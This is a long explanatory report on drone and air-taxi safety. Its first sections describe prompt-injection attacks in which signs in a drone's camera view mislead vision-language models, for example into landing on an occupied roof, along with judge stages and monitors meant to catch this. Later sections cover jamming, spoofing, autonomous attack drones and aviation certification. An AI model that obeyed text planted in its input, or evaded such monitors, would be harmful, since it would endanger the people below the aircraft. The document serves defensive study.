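- **Judge:** compare the list with the user's request and safety rules for the task, and decide whether the text is helpful or misleading.
- **Act:** follow the helpful text in place of the request, or ignore the misleading text and carry out the request.

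With this defence, the systems followed misleading text in an average of 2.46% of cases across image editing and robot tasks. Most models still followed more than 95% of the helpful text, although DeepSeek's model did much worse. A filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped all the misleading text in the image-editing test but also removed all the helpful text.

There is much less evidence for drones. Chang and colleagues recreated CHAI's landing problem but showed only one example, which is not enough to establish a success rate. In it, an unprotected model chose an occupied roof, while the defended system detected the people, rejected the sign and chose a safe site.

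The defence is also slower because it makes three calls instead of one. If each took two seconds, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 100 metres before it had an answer, so it would need to slow down or hover. An attacker could also try to mislead the judge, which has to read the suspicious text. Chang and colleagues argue that having to deceive two stages makes an attack harder, but they expect attackers to adapt.

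False warnings are particularly difficult to detect. A fake "closed" sign on an empty landing pad looks just like a real one, and nothing else in the picture contradicts it. The judge would probably accept the sign, and the drone would go elsewhere.

### Limiting what a sign can change

One defence is for the model to take orders only from the operator and treat what the camera captures only as information about the scene. Telling the model to do this helps but is unreliable. Ling and colleagues compared instructions to ignore text with software that masks text before the image reaches the model. Masking all text worked best, but it also hid useful signs. Masking only suspicious text left more of those signs visible but stopped fewer attacks.

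Burbano and colleagues object that robots in public places have to understand strangers. For example, a self-driving car may need to read a road worker's sign. This objection is weaker for a parcel drone, which has one operator and can receive airspace closures through its flight-planning software. Such a drone loses relatively little by ignoring text, as long as the operator keeps the closures up to date.

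One compromise is to let text make the drone more cautious but never less. The drone could rule out a landing site marked "closed" but would ignore a "safe to land" sign. This would block CHAI's roof attack if the software enforced the rule reliably. An attacker could still force the drone to a particular site by putting false "closed" signs on all the others, or leave a drone with low charge nowhere to land. The drone would therefore need a prepared site that only the operator could close.

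Restricting the model to a short list of commands also limits the damage. Burbano and colleagues imagine a sign that makes a police drone reboot in mid-air, which would be impossible if the flight software accepted only the number of a landing site. But the list doesn't help the model choose correctly. In CHAI's landing test, the model had only two roofs to choose from, and the sign still misled GPT-4o more than 70% of the time. The restriction works best when every option on the list is acceptable, for example when the operator has prepared all the sites. In that case, simple rules could often replace the vision-language model.

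Asking the same model twice adds little protection. If a sign had a 72.8% chance of misleading the model at each look, and the two looks were independent, it would mislead the model both times about 53% of the time. But Ortiz's second look uses the same model, and the sign is now larger in the picture, so the figure could be much closer to 73%. *SoK* warns that when one language model monitors another, the same text may similarly mislead both. It recommends monitors that fail in different ways from the system they watch.

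Lidar is a better check because it measures shapes and does not read words. Ortiz's drone finds flat areas with a neural network that estimates distance from the camera image, and uses lidar mainly to calculate positions. Its software could also use the lidar readings to reject a roof covered in debris or people, with no extra sensor. A thermal camera could also help find people. Neither sensor can show whether a flat roof is strong enough to hold the drone, so the vision-language model could still help rank the remaining sites. A simple monitor could then reject any choice that failed the physical checks, whatever reason the model gave.

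## Military drones and their effect on civil services

Most of the evidence about attacks on drones comes from laboratories and test ranges, but in Ukraine both armies constantly jam each other's drones. Designers have responded by removing the radio links that a jammer can reach. The fighting also affects civil aviation, because interference crosses borders and air defences may mistake a delivery drone for an attacking one.

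### How jamming changed the drones

A remotely piloted attack drone sends video to its pilot, who steers it by radio. A jammer near the target overpowers the more distant pilot's signal, so the link tends to fail as the drone nears the target, when the pilot needs it most.

Some drones are instead controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Radio noise doesn't affect light in the fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture. But the cable can snag or break, and its length usually limits the drone to a few tens of kilometres. A drone sent to a refinery hundreds of kilometres away has to navigate by itself, typically by using satellite navigation to follow stored coordinates. Both sides also attack satellite navigation. RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones* describes Ukrainian plans to falsify satellite signals nationwide.

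Visual navigation avoids the satellites. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes how the V2U, a Russian attack drone, compares live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. In a simple version of this method, software slides one image over the other and looks for the best match:

best offset = the (u, v) that maximises Σ camera(x, y) × stored(x + u, y + v)

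The sum covers all the pixels, after the software evens out brightness and contrast. A camera 200 metres up with a 60-degree field of view and 640 pixels across covers about 36 centimetres of ground per pixel. An offset of 50 pixels means the drone is about 18 metres from its estimated position. Snow, smoke or recent destruction can spoil the match.

Onboard target recognition takes over the pilot's other job, finding the target. Until recently, armies used it mainly for the "last mile", in which a pilot picks the target and software follows it to impact. A fully autonomous drone also chooses the target itself. Some designs combine onboard AI with remote control. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes a drone with an AI module and a radio modem, whose operators can take manual control from up to 150 kilometres away.

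Removing the link protects the drone from jamming but also removes the chance to call off the attack.

| Design | What radio interference can disrupt | Can a person stop the attack after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio piloting | Video and commands | Yes, while the link works |
| Fibre-optic piloting | Nothing on the control link | Yes, while the cable is intact |
| Stored coordinates with satellite navigation | The position estimate | Only if the drone also has a command link |
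| Radio piloting with last-mile tracking | Video and commands before the software locks on | Only if the link survives |
| Visual navigation and target recognition, no radio | Nothing | No |

Even with last-mile tracking, nobody can stop a drone that loses its link after locking on. If it locks on from a kilometre away while flying at 100 kilometres an hour, a child could walk into view during the 36 seconds before it hits.

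Like an autonomous drone, a drone with stored coordinates and no command link cannot be recalled. But its operator chose the exact point of impact before launch, while an operator who relies on target recognition chose only an area and a type of object.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Several Ukrainian drones on their way to targets in Russia ended up over NATO countries in May 2026. One hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter on a NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia. The next day, a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and sent Lithuania's parliament into shelters. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania blamed false Russian satellite signals for steering the drones off course.

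Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He said they could reach 450 kilometres, but Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the range was measured. Russia has frequently denied interfering with navigation in Europe.

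The 450-kilometre range probably applies to aircraft at high altitude. Over flat ground, an aircraft must fly at about 16,000 metres to be in direct line of sight of a ground transmitter that far away, or somewhat lower if the antenna is on a tall mast or the atmosphere bends the signal. For a drone at 1,000 metres, the line of sight is only about 113 kilometres, and Estonia is nearly 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad at its closest point. Transmitters elsewhere in Russia, closer to the drones' routes, may therefore have caused some of the diversions. The count of 36 antennas shows that Russia has built up its equipment, but does not link any particular antenna to a stray drone.

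Another possible explanation, which some European officials considered, is that the drones were autonomous and picked the wrong targets themselves (Schifrin and Kopelev, *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*). Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, replied that the two drones examined were not of that type. The details are classified, so outsiders can't check her claim.

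Russian interference is still the most likely cause. The interference increases when Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. Ukraine has accepted that the drones were its own and apologised to Estonia. RNT Foundation's *Russia attacks NATO with drones* (2026) points out that, if Lithuania is right, Ukraine still uses some drones that depend on GPS.

It is less clear that Russia chose where the drones went. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?* reports that a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman said Moscow was acting deliberately. But steering a drone to a chosen country is much harder than confusing it, and Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist quoted by RUSI, says that much spoofing simply broadcasts incorrect timing, which confuses drones.

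A later incident supports this doubt. On the night of 15 September, NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera drone carrying explosives over Lithuania. President Gitanas Nausėda said that, according to preliminary information, Ukrainian electronic warfare had knocked it off course (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026). Ukraine had no reason to send an armed drone into a friendly country. If its defences diverted this one by accident, Russia's could also have diverted drones by accident, though Russia has more to gain from such incursions.

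### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported the findings of the Ukrainian investigators and officers who examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said the attack would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians.

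According to these investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Some parts of this account are better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drone by radio | Investigators found no antennas, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting | Strong, if the Ukrainian account is accurate |
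| Russia put AI-capable computers in such drones | *New York Times* reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were | Strong |
| The software could recognise propane tanks | Ukrainian officials say they read this in unencrypted code on the module | Plausible, but depends on the officials |
| The fatal drone was aiming at the tanks | Investigators inferred this from the code and the destination | Likely |
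| The software selected the three people as targets | None | Unsupported |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the published photographs don't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Yildirim's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (2026).

The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomous targeting by themselves, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a radio. The V2U used a Jetson for visual navigation, which involves no choice of target, so DroneXL isn't quite right to argue that a drone flying to stored coordinates would have no use for one. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mainly on the code, which outside experts would need to examine.

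"Fully autonomous" is also a slightly misleading description, because people chose the city, the petrol station and the type of object, leaving software to select the final aim point. The deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, since the drone hit the wall while flying around an apartment building. A pilot watching the video might have prevented the collision, but better target recognition would not have.

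The city's acting mayor said Russian drones hit its petrol stations 54 times in 24 days that July, according to DroneXL. Nobody has published how many of those drones were autonomous, so the error rates of the autonomous and piloted ones cannot be compared. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes Russia is looking for the system's mistakes to fix them.

### Captured computers, decoys and swarms

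Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, which left their computers largely intact. The stored terrain images can reveal a drone's planned route. The target-recognition model is more valuable, because a defender that copies it can test decoys and camouflage against it thousands of times on an ordinary computer. The defender could also retrain the model for its own drones.

Encryption would make this harder, but as with command links, whoever captures the drone may be able to extract the key. Loading the key into temporary memory just before launch is safer, because the key disappears when the battery runs out. The same method would protect a delivery drone's maps and customer addresses from a thief who forced it down.

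Poland's defence minister warned that Russia could launch captured Ukrainian drones at NATO countries and blame Ukraine, according to razomua.media's *Intercepted Drone as a Weapon*. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) reports that Lithuania issued a similar warning in August. Neither warning is evidence that Russia has done this, but the possibility means that investigators cannot identify a drone's operator from its make alone.

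A defender can try to fool target recognition with a dummy propane tank, a sheet over a real one, or a printed adversarial pattern. The close-range umbrella tests described earlier show that patterns can mislead commercial tracking software, but an attack drone's software is different. There seems to be no public account of either army fooling the other's target recognition in this way. A decoy also has to be placed where a strike on it would be harmless. If a defender only hides the real tanks, the drone may select another object or fly on until it crashes.

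The drones in Zaporizhzhia flew as a group but probably weren't a swarm in the strict sense, because they weren't transmitting and so couldn't share data by radio. Sharing would let drones correct one another's mistakes. Suppose each of six drones has a 10% chance of mistaking a decoy for a real target, and the group attacks only if at least four agree. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the group is fooled is:

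15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0013

That is about one in 800. But six copies of the same model, given similar views of the same decoy, will tend to make the same mistake. In the worst case, the chance of a mistake stays at 10% and the vote adds only false confidence.

Combining location estimates from several drones has a similar weakness. If six drones average their estimates of a target's location, one false report that is 600 metres off moves the average by 100 metres. Using the median, the middle value, largely removes the effect of one bad report, but not of a false satellite signal that shifts all six estimates equally. Delivery drones that share obstacle reports would face the same problem, and an attacker who compromised one could close a route for all of them.

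### Onboard autonomy or human approval

Armies have practical reasons to want autonomy. A drone that doesn't need a control link keeps working under jamming and doesn't need a pilot near the front, where pilots have become prime targets. Kramer also reports the humanitarian argument that a weapon able to examine its target and turn away should kill fewer bystanders than unguided bombs and ordinary shells, which can't detect what they will hit. Some experts think future weapons should be required to have this ability.

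This argument is much stronger when the alternative is an unguided shell than when it is a piloted drone. It also depends on the army training its software to avoid civilians. In Zaporizhzhia, Russia apparently trained its software to recognise civilian objects as targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross objects in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. Critics also doubt that software can recognise people whom the laws of war protect, such as wounded soldiers, Swissinfo reports. On camera, a wounded soldier may look almost the same as one lying down to shoot.

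Even a low error rate can produce frequent mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly matches one harmless object in 1,000 to a target, and a drone examines 1,000 such objects on a flight. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a person reviewed every match and rejected nine out of ten false ones, the chance of approving at least one false match would fall to about 10%.

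That benefit depends on a person having enough time and information to disagree with the software. Amnesty International and Access Now, quoted by Yildirim, object to language models that generate and rank targets, partly because of the speed and scale at which the models work. Someone who approves a target every few seconds from a small, blurred image may reject very few of the false ones.

Much of the disagreement is about what a weapon should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it needs human approval for each strike and turns away without it, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. If it attacks anyway, it will strike without approval whenever the link is jammed. Fibre-optic control avoids this problem at short range, but no method does so reliably at long range. An army that requires human approval for every strike must therefore accept that some attacks will fail.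 This is a real military disadvantage, but a reasonable one where civilians are likely to be near the target.

Governments have begun to write rules but disagree about whether to make them binding. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave an expert group two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The states will decide later whether to make it a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

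The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, since the experts had already spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to a UN transcript. The new mandate at least requires them to produce an instrument rather than a set of elements for one.

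The definition of an autonomous weapon may matter as much as the legal form of the rules. The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In Zaporizhzhia, a person selected the target if it was the petrol station, but software selected it if it was the propane tank. A loose definition could let an army avoid the rules by having an officer approve a whole district as a target.

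The UN and the ICRC want to ban two types of autonomous weapon, those with unpredictable effects and those designed to target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The second ban would not obviously cover a drone trained to hit propane tanks. Existing law prohibits deliberate attacks on civilian objects, whether a person or a machine selects the target, so the main gap for such attacks is enforcement.

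### Interference with civil services

People far from the fighting already notice the interference. Reuters reports that phone networks near Kaliningrad get worse during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. Online bus timetables stop working in Klaipėda, a Lithuanian city 50 kilometres from the border, because they rely on GPS tracking.

A delivery drone service in Klaipėda should expect at least as much interference as the buses, because a drone at 90 metres has fewer obstacles between it and a distant transmitter than a bus in a street. If the drone uses the phone network for its command link, it could lose both its position fix and contact with its supervisor during the same attack.

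Alerts also stop flights that have no technical problem. When a stray drone closes an airport, a delivery operator in the same city may have to land its whole fleet within minutes. Nausėda said Lithuania has very little time to respond, partly because Vilnius is near the border. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in 12 minutes.

### Shared parts and methods

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it sells the computer to students, developers and startups and cannot track it after the sale. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, according to DroneXL. The same computer would also suit a delivery drone that navigates by camera. Export controls can raise the price and slow shipments, but resellers make the controls hard to enforce. Stricter rules would also affect civil companies whose drones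 need such computers to fly safely without GPS.

Visual navigation makes honest operators' drones safer, but criminals could copy the method as well as buy the parts. Receivers that detect Remote ID or control signals would miss a drone that navigates by camera and transmits nothing, and jammers would not affect it.

DroneXL reports that US intelligence linked Russia's military intelligence service to an explosive drone found beside a Ukrainian cargo aircraft at Leipzig/Halle, a civil airport. DroneXL also cautions that not every reported drone incident is real, which matters because a false report can also close an airport.

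### When air defences meet a delivery drone

Operators often can't tell from radar what kind of drone they have detected. On 13 September 2026, an object crossed Lithuania towards Kaliningrad in about 20 minutes. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the national crisis centre, said it was probably a drone and did not rule out that it belonged to a smuggler, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says drone likely crossed airspace into Kaliningrad* (2026). Military radar had recorded only a moving point with a speed, height and location, and a parcel drone would look similar.

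There seems to be no public case of a counter-drone system bringing down a delivery drone or air taxi by mistake. But few such aircraft have flown near these systems, and mistakes could increase quickly as traffic grows. In a city with 1,000 legitimate drone flights a day and one hostile flight a year, a system that misidentifies one legitimate flight in 1,000 would raise 365 false alarms a year and at most one correct alarm.

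The harm from a false alarm depends on how the defenders respond.

| Response | Likely effect on a legitimate drone |
|---|---|
| Jamming the command link | It starts its lost-link routine |
| Jamming satellite signals | It has to rely on its motion sensors and camera |
| Spoofing satellite signals | It may fly off course without an alarm |
| Gunfire, missiles or an interceptor drone | It falls on whatever is below |

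Jamming and spoofing can affect every aircraft in range, including those the defenders have correctly identified as harmless. In 2025, counter-drone equipment caused false collision alerts on airliners in Washington, according to an FAA analysis. Gunfire and interceptors affect fewer aircraft but make a wrong identification much more dangerous.

Defenders cannot jam or spoof an autonomous weapon that has no radio link or satellite receiver, so they have to destroy it physically, which is more dangerous. The more common such weapons become, the more the safety of a delivery company's flights depends on air defence crews knowing which flights are legitimate.

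Delivery companies can help air defence crews recognise their drones by sharing flight plans with the authorities and keeping to predictable routes. However, a drone that leaves its route because of interference would then look more suspicious. And if crews trust every flight with a shared plan, an attacker with a stolen traffic service account could register an attack drone as a delivery. Crews therefore need to check each flight against radar and contact the operator, which only works if someone answers within the few minutes available.

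## What a safety argument must show when someone may attack

Before a passenger aircraft enters service, its maker must persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. Aviation has a mature method for doing this when parts fail by chance, but it works much less well when someone may cause the failure deliberately, or when part of the software learned its behaviour from data.

### Severity and maximum failure rates

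Engineers begin by listing failure conditions, the ways in which an aircraft could lose a function it needs, such as thrust on one side. They rank each condition by its effect and look up the highest rate the regulator allows. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance for large airliners, matches severity to probability in this way. The usual limits are:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level |
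|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The software level determines how strictly developers must write and check the code. It takes the place of a failure rate because software doesn't wear out or break at a measurable hourly rate.

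The limit of one in a billion per flight hour is based on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Engineers therefore aimed for no more than one such accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each one a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

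Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from its parts. Suppose an air taxi can fly on either of two computers, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is ten times better than the limit, but hidden failures can push the rate above it. If the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of service about 0.5% of the time. The rate of losing both computers then rises to 10⁻⁵ × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 50 times the limit. The rate is higher still if one computer failure in 100 has a cause that also stops the other computer. It is then 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the limit.

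EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024), its collected rules for small air taxis, tell designers to avoid any pair of failures that could together be catastrophic if one can stay hidden. Designs in the stricter of EASA's two categories must also survive any single failure. EUROCAE's *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025) helps manufacturers look for shared causes of failure in the systems that keep an air taxi in the air.

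### Which limits apply to air taxis

In Europe, the strictest limit applies to piloted air taxis that carry paying passengers or fly over cities. EASA puts them in its Enhanced category, which has the same one-in-a-billion limit as airliners, according to Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Europe Sets High Safety Bar For UAM With eVTOL Certification Rules* (2019). The Basic category covers personal and rural flying. Tauszig explains in *Special Condition VTOL* that EASA gave the most protection to commercial passengers and people under the flight path.

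The American limits depend on the aircraft's size. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) would also have taken into account whether passengers were paying. The final policy dropped this, and The Air Current reports that its four levels depend only on seats and weight, much like existing policy for aeroplanes and helicopters. For small conventional aeroplanes, the FAA's limit can be one in 10 million or one in 100 million, so a small American air taxi could face a looser limit than a European one.

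The difference would matter in a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 air taxis each fly 2,000 hours a year, and each has 100 catastrophic failure conditions exactly at the limit. With a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the fleet would have a fatal accident about every five years. With a limit of one in 100 million, it would have two a year.

The FAA and EASA both wrote their air taxi rules for aircraft with a crew on board. The FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, published in July 2025, covers battery-powered designs with up to six passenger seats, and its criteria include a cockpit voice recorder with a channel for each pilot station. The FAA can add or replace criteria for an unusual design, but it must first publish them for comment. China certified the pilotless EH216-S under special conditions for that model.

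The safety argument for a pilotless aircraft also can't rely on an onboard crew to correct failures. EASA lets a manufacturer count on the crew to do this if they have enough time and information, their workload is manageable, and the task doesn't require exceptional skill. A remote supervisor might meet those conditions when workload is low, but an attack could cut the command link or create problems on several aircraft at once.

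A parachute also cannot make up for a weak design. EASA treats it as a last resort, and the aircraft must meet its limits without one. EASA also warns that a parachute that opens by accident is likely to be catastrophic in some phases of flight. On a pilotless aircraft, an attacker could therefore use whatever triggers the parachute automatically or by remote command.

### What 5,000 safe flights can prove

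The rule of thumb applied earlier to the 5,000 Hefei flights that 闫 reported, three divided by the number of flights, comes from a short calculation. Suppose none had an accident, and that each flight has the same unknown chance p of one. The chance of n flights in a row without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

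For 5,000 flights, p is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000 per flight. The true accident rate may be far lower, but the flights alone can't show that.

To show an accident rate below one in 10 million flights, an operator would need about 30 million flights without an accident. At the Hefei pace, this would take about 9,000 years, assuming the count began with the operating certificate in March 2025. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making 30 flights a day, would take under three years, but the public would be exposed to the risk while it was still being measured. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47 million flights.

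The FAA expects about 300 hours of dedicated function and reliability testing for an air taxi. By the same rule, 300 hours without a catastrophic failure show only that the rate of such failures is probably below one in 100 hours. This testing is good at finding gross faults, but detailed analysis has to support the rest of the safety claim.

The calculation also assumes that future flights resemble past ones. Strictly, flights made before a major software update no longer count, and a sightseeing loop over a park is weak evidence about a route between office towers. Even 30 million flights would give no evidence of whether the aircraft could withstand an attack that nobody tried during them.

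### An attacker chooses the moment

Suppose that losing the position estimate would cause a crash only during the last 20 seconds of a ten-minute flight. If the estimate fails at random once in 100,000 flights, only a thirtieth of those failures happen in the last 20 seconds, so they cause one crash in 3 million flights. An attacker with a jammer can wait for those 20 seconds, so the factor of one thirtieth does not apply to attacks.

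Attackers can also make failures coincide. An engineer might multiply the chances of losing satellite navigation, of fog blinding the camera, and of losing the command link, and get a tiny probability. But an attacker can wait for fog and then jam both the navigation signal and the command link.

A risk estimate for attacks would need at least two numbers:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

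Flight records are a poor guide to how likely someone is to attempt an attack or to succeed. The chance of an attempt depends on politics, money and how attractive the target is. The chance of success can jump from nearly zero to nearly one when someone publishes a working attack tool, whereas a motor's failure rate changes slowly. Unlike motor faults, attackers also respond to the designer's precautions by looking for another way in.

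### Rating threats by difficulty and effect

Aviation security standards replace the failure rate with a judgement about how hard an attack would be. DO-326A sets out the process, DO-356A the methods, and DO-355A what operators and makers must do once the aircraft is in service. Their European twins are ED-202A, ED-203A and ED-204A. In outline, the maker:

1. lists the ways into each system and the harm an attacker could cause there;
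2. takes the severity of that harm from the safety analysis;
3. judges the knowledge, equipment and access that the attack requires;
4. adds protections until the most harmful attacks are also very difficult;
5. tests whether the protections work.

For a pilotless air taxi, the ratings might look like this:

| Threat | Worst effect | Difficulty | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password for the booking system | Minor | Low | Yes, if bookings can't reach the flight software |
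| Jamming the command link in cruise | Major | Low | Yes, if the aircraft can finish the flight alone |
| Slow false drift in satellite position near the pad | Catastrophic | Moderate | No, unless the aircraft has another source of position |
| Malicious update with a valid signature | Catastrophic, across the fleet | High | Only with separate build teams and staged releases |

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), written by specialists from manufacturers including Boeing and Honeywell, describes how developers assign security assurance levels, which resemble the software levels used for safety. Protections against the most severe threats get level 3, which requires the most thorough search for weaknesses.

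This approach suits deliberate attacks better than a failure rate does, but the difficulty ratings are only as reliable as the judgment of the experts who make them. For example, making a collision-avoidance system detect a nearby aircraft that doesn't exist looked impractical for years, until researchers did it in a laboratory. A difficulty rating therefore needs a review date, and an early review whenever someone demonstrates a relevant attack.

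The standards also focus on the aircraft, and in early 2024 the association found no equivalent security standard for developing ground software. That gap is more serious without a pilot, because control rooms and fleet software take over some of the pilot's work.

### Software without a complete specification

Conventional flight software starts from written requirements. One might be that the aircraft must stop descending if lidar measures less than two metres to an object below. A reviewer can find the code that does this, and a tester can try distances just above and below two metres. For the most critical software, the main standard, DO-178C, also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

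These tests reveal little about a neural network because its behaviour comes from its trained weights. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, and processing one photograph can run nearly all of it. Engineers can set a clear goal, such as "detect people on the landing pad", but they can't break it down into rules about pixels, so the training images have to supply the missing detail. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe what such a system does.

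Sheh and colleagues illustrate the problem with two machines that catch a ball. One uses equations, so an engineer could adapt it to the Moon by changing the value for gravity. The other learned from many throws and contains no such value. It could relearn the task on the Moon, but nobody could tell whether some of its behaviour still relied on Earth's gravity. Accident investigators would have a similar difficulty, since they need to find out why a component acted as it did.

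EASA, in its concept paper of March 2024, asks developers to turn a model's errors into a failure probability that the ordinary safety analysis can use. Suppose a detector misses the person in 20 of 10,000 test images of occupied landing pads. After allowing for chance, its true error rate could be about 0.3%. If the software needs five clear images in a row before it lands, and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the person every time is:

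0.003⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³

But if the detector misses someone because their grey coat blends into grey concrete, it will probably miss them in all five images, and the chance of missing them stays near 0.3%. If somebody is standing on the pad at one landing in 1,000, the aircraft would land on a person about once in 330,000 landings. The result depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent, which EASA asks applicants to check when they rely on duplicate components.

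The paper also describes statistical bounds on how much worse a model may perform in use than in testing. These bounds apply to the average over all inputs, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. A bound can therefore be correct even if a particular printed pattern fools the detector every time.

EASA therefore adds three security objectives. The developer must identify threats specific to machine learning, document protections against them, and verify that the protections work. The threats include misleading inputs, tampering with training data, and repeatedly querying a model to learn how to attack it. For tampered training data, EASA suggests STRIP, the test that blends images to reveal a planted trigger.

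The agency knows of no commonly recognised protection that has proved effective in all cases, and it expects security to degrade faster than in standard aviation technology. It wants systems with learned components to fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the burden of keeping the aircraft safe from the model to the rest of the aircraft.

### The state of the AI standards

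Most of the relevant documents are still drafts. In early December 2026, the position was:

| Document | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works under their oversight | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds advanced automation and more AI techniques | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |
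| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development and approval of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| EUROCAE report on AI security | Information security concerns for AI-based systems | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

The third issue matters most for pilotless flight. EASA (2026) released it in June and explained that it covers operations where the human is remote or absent. A learned component that makes decisions on a pilotless air taxi could therefore fall under the newest and least settled part of the guidance.

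EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act and intends it as a base for AI rules across aviation. The proposal focuses on AI assistance and teamwork between people and AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are jointly developing ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the two organisations hoped to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists publication for the end of December. A further delay would not be surprising, since the group still had a meeting scheduled for 7 December.

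The first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, according to The Air Current. A frozen model doesn't change in service, and supervised learning uses examples labelled with correct answers. A landing-pad detector would qualify, but most vision-language models probably would not, because much of their training uses other methods. EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

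The Aerospace Industries Association complained in 2024 that this work dealt with accidental errors but not deliberate attacks. It wanted the first edition to cover security and warned that regulators might otherwise be unable to approve products. EUROCAE's planned security report partly answers the complaint, but a report that assesses concerns gives manufacturers less to certify against than a standard would.

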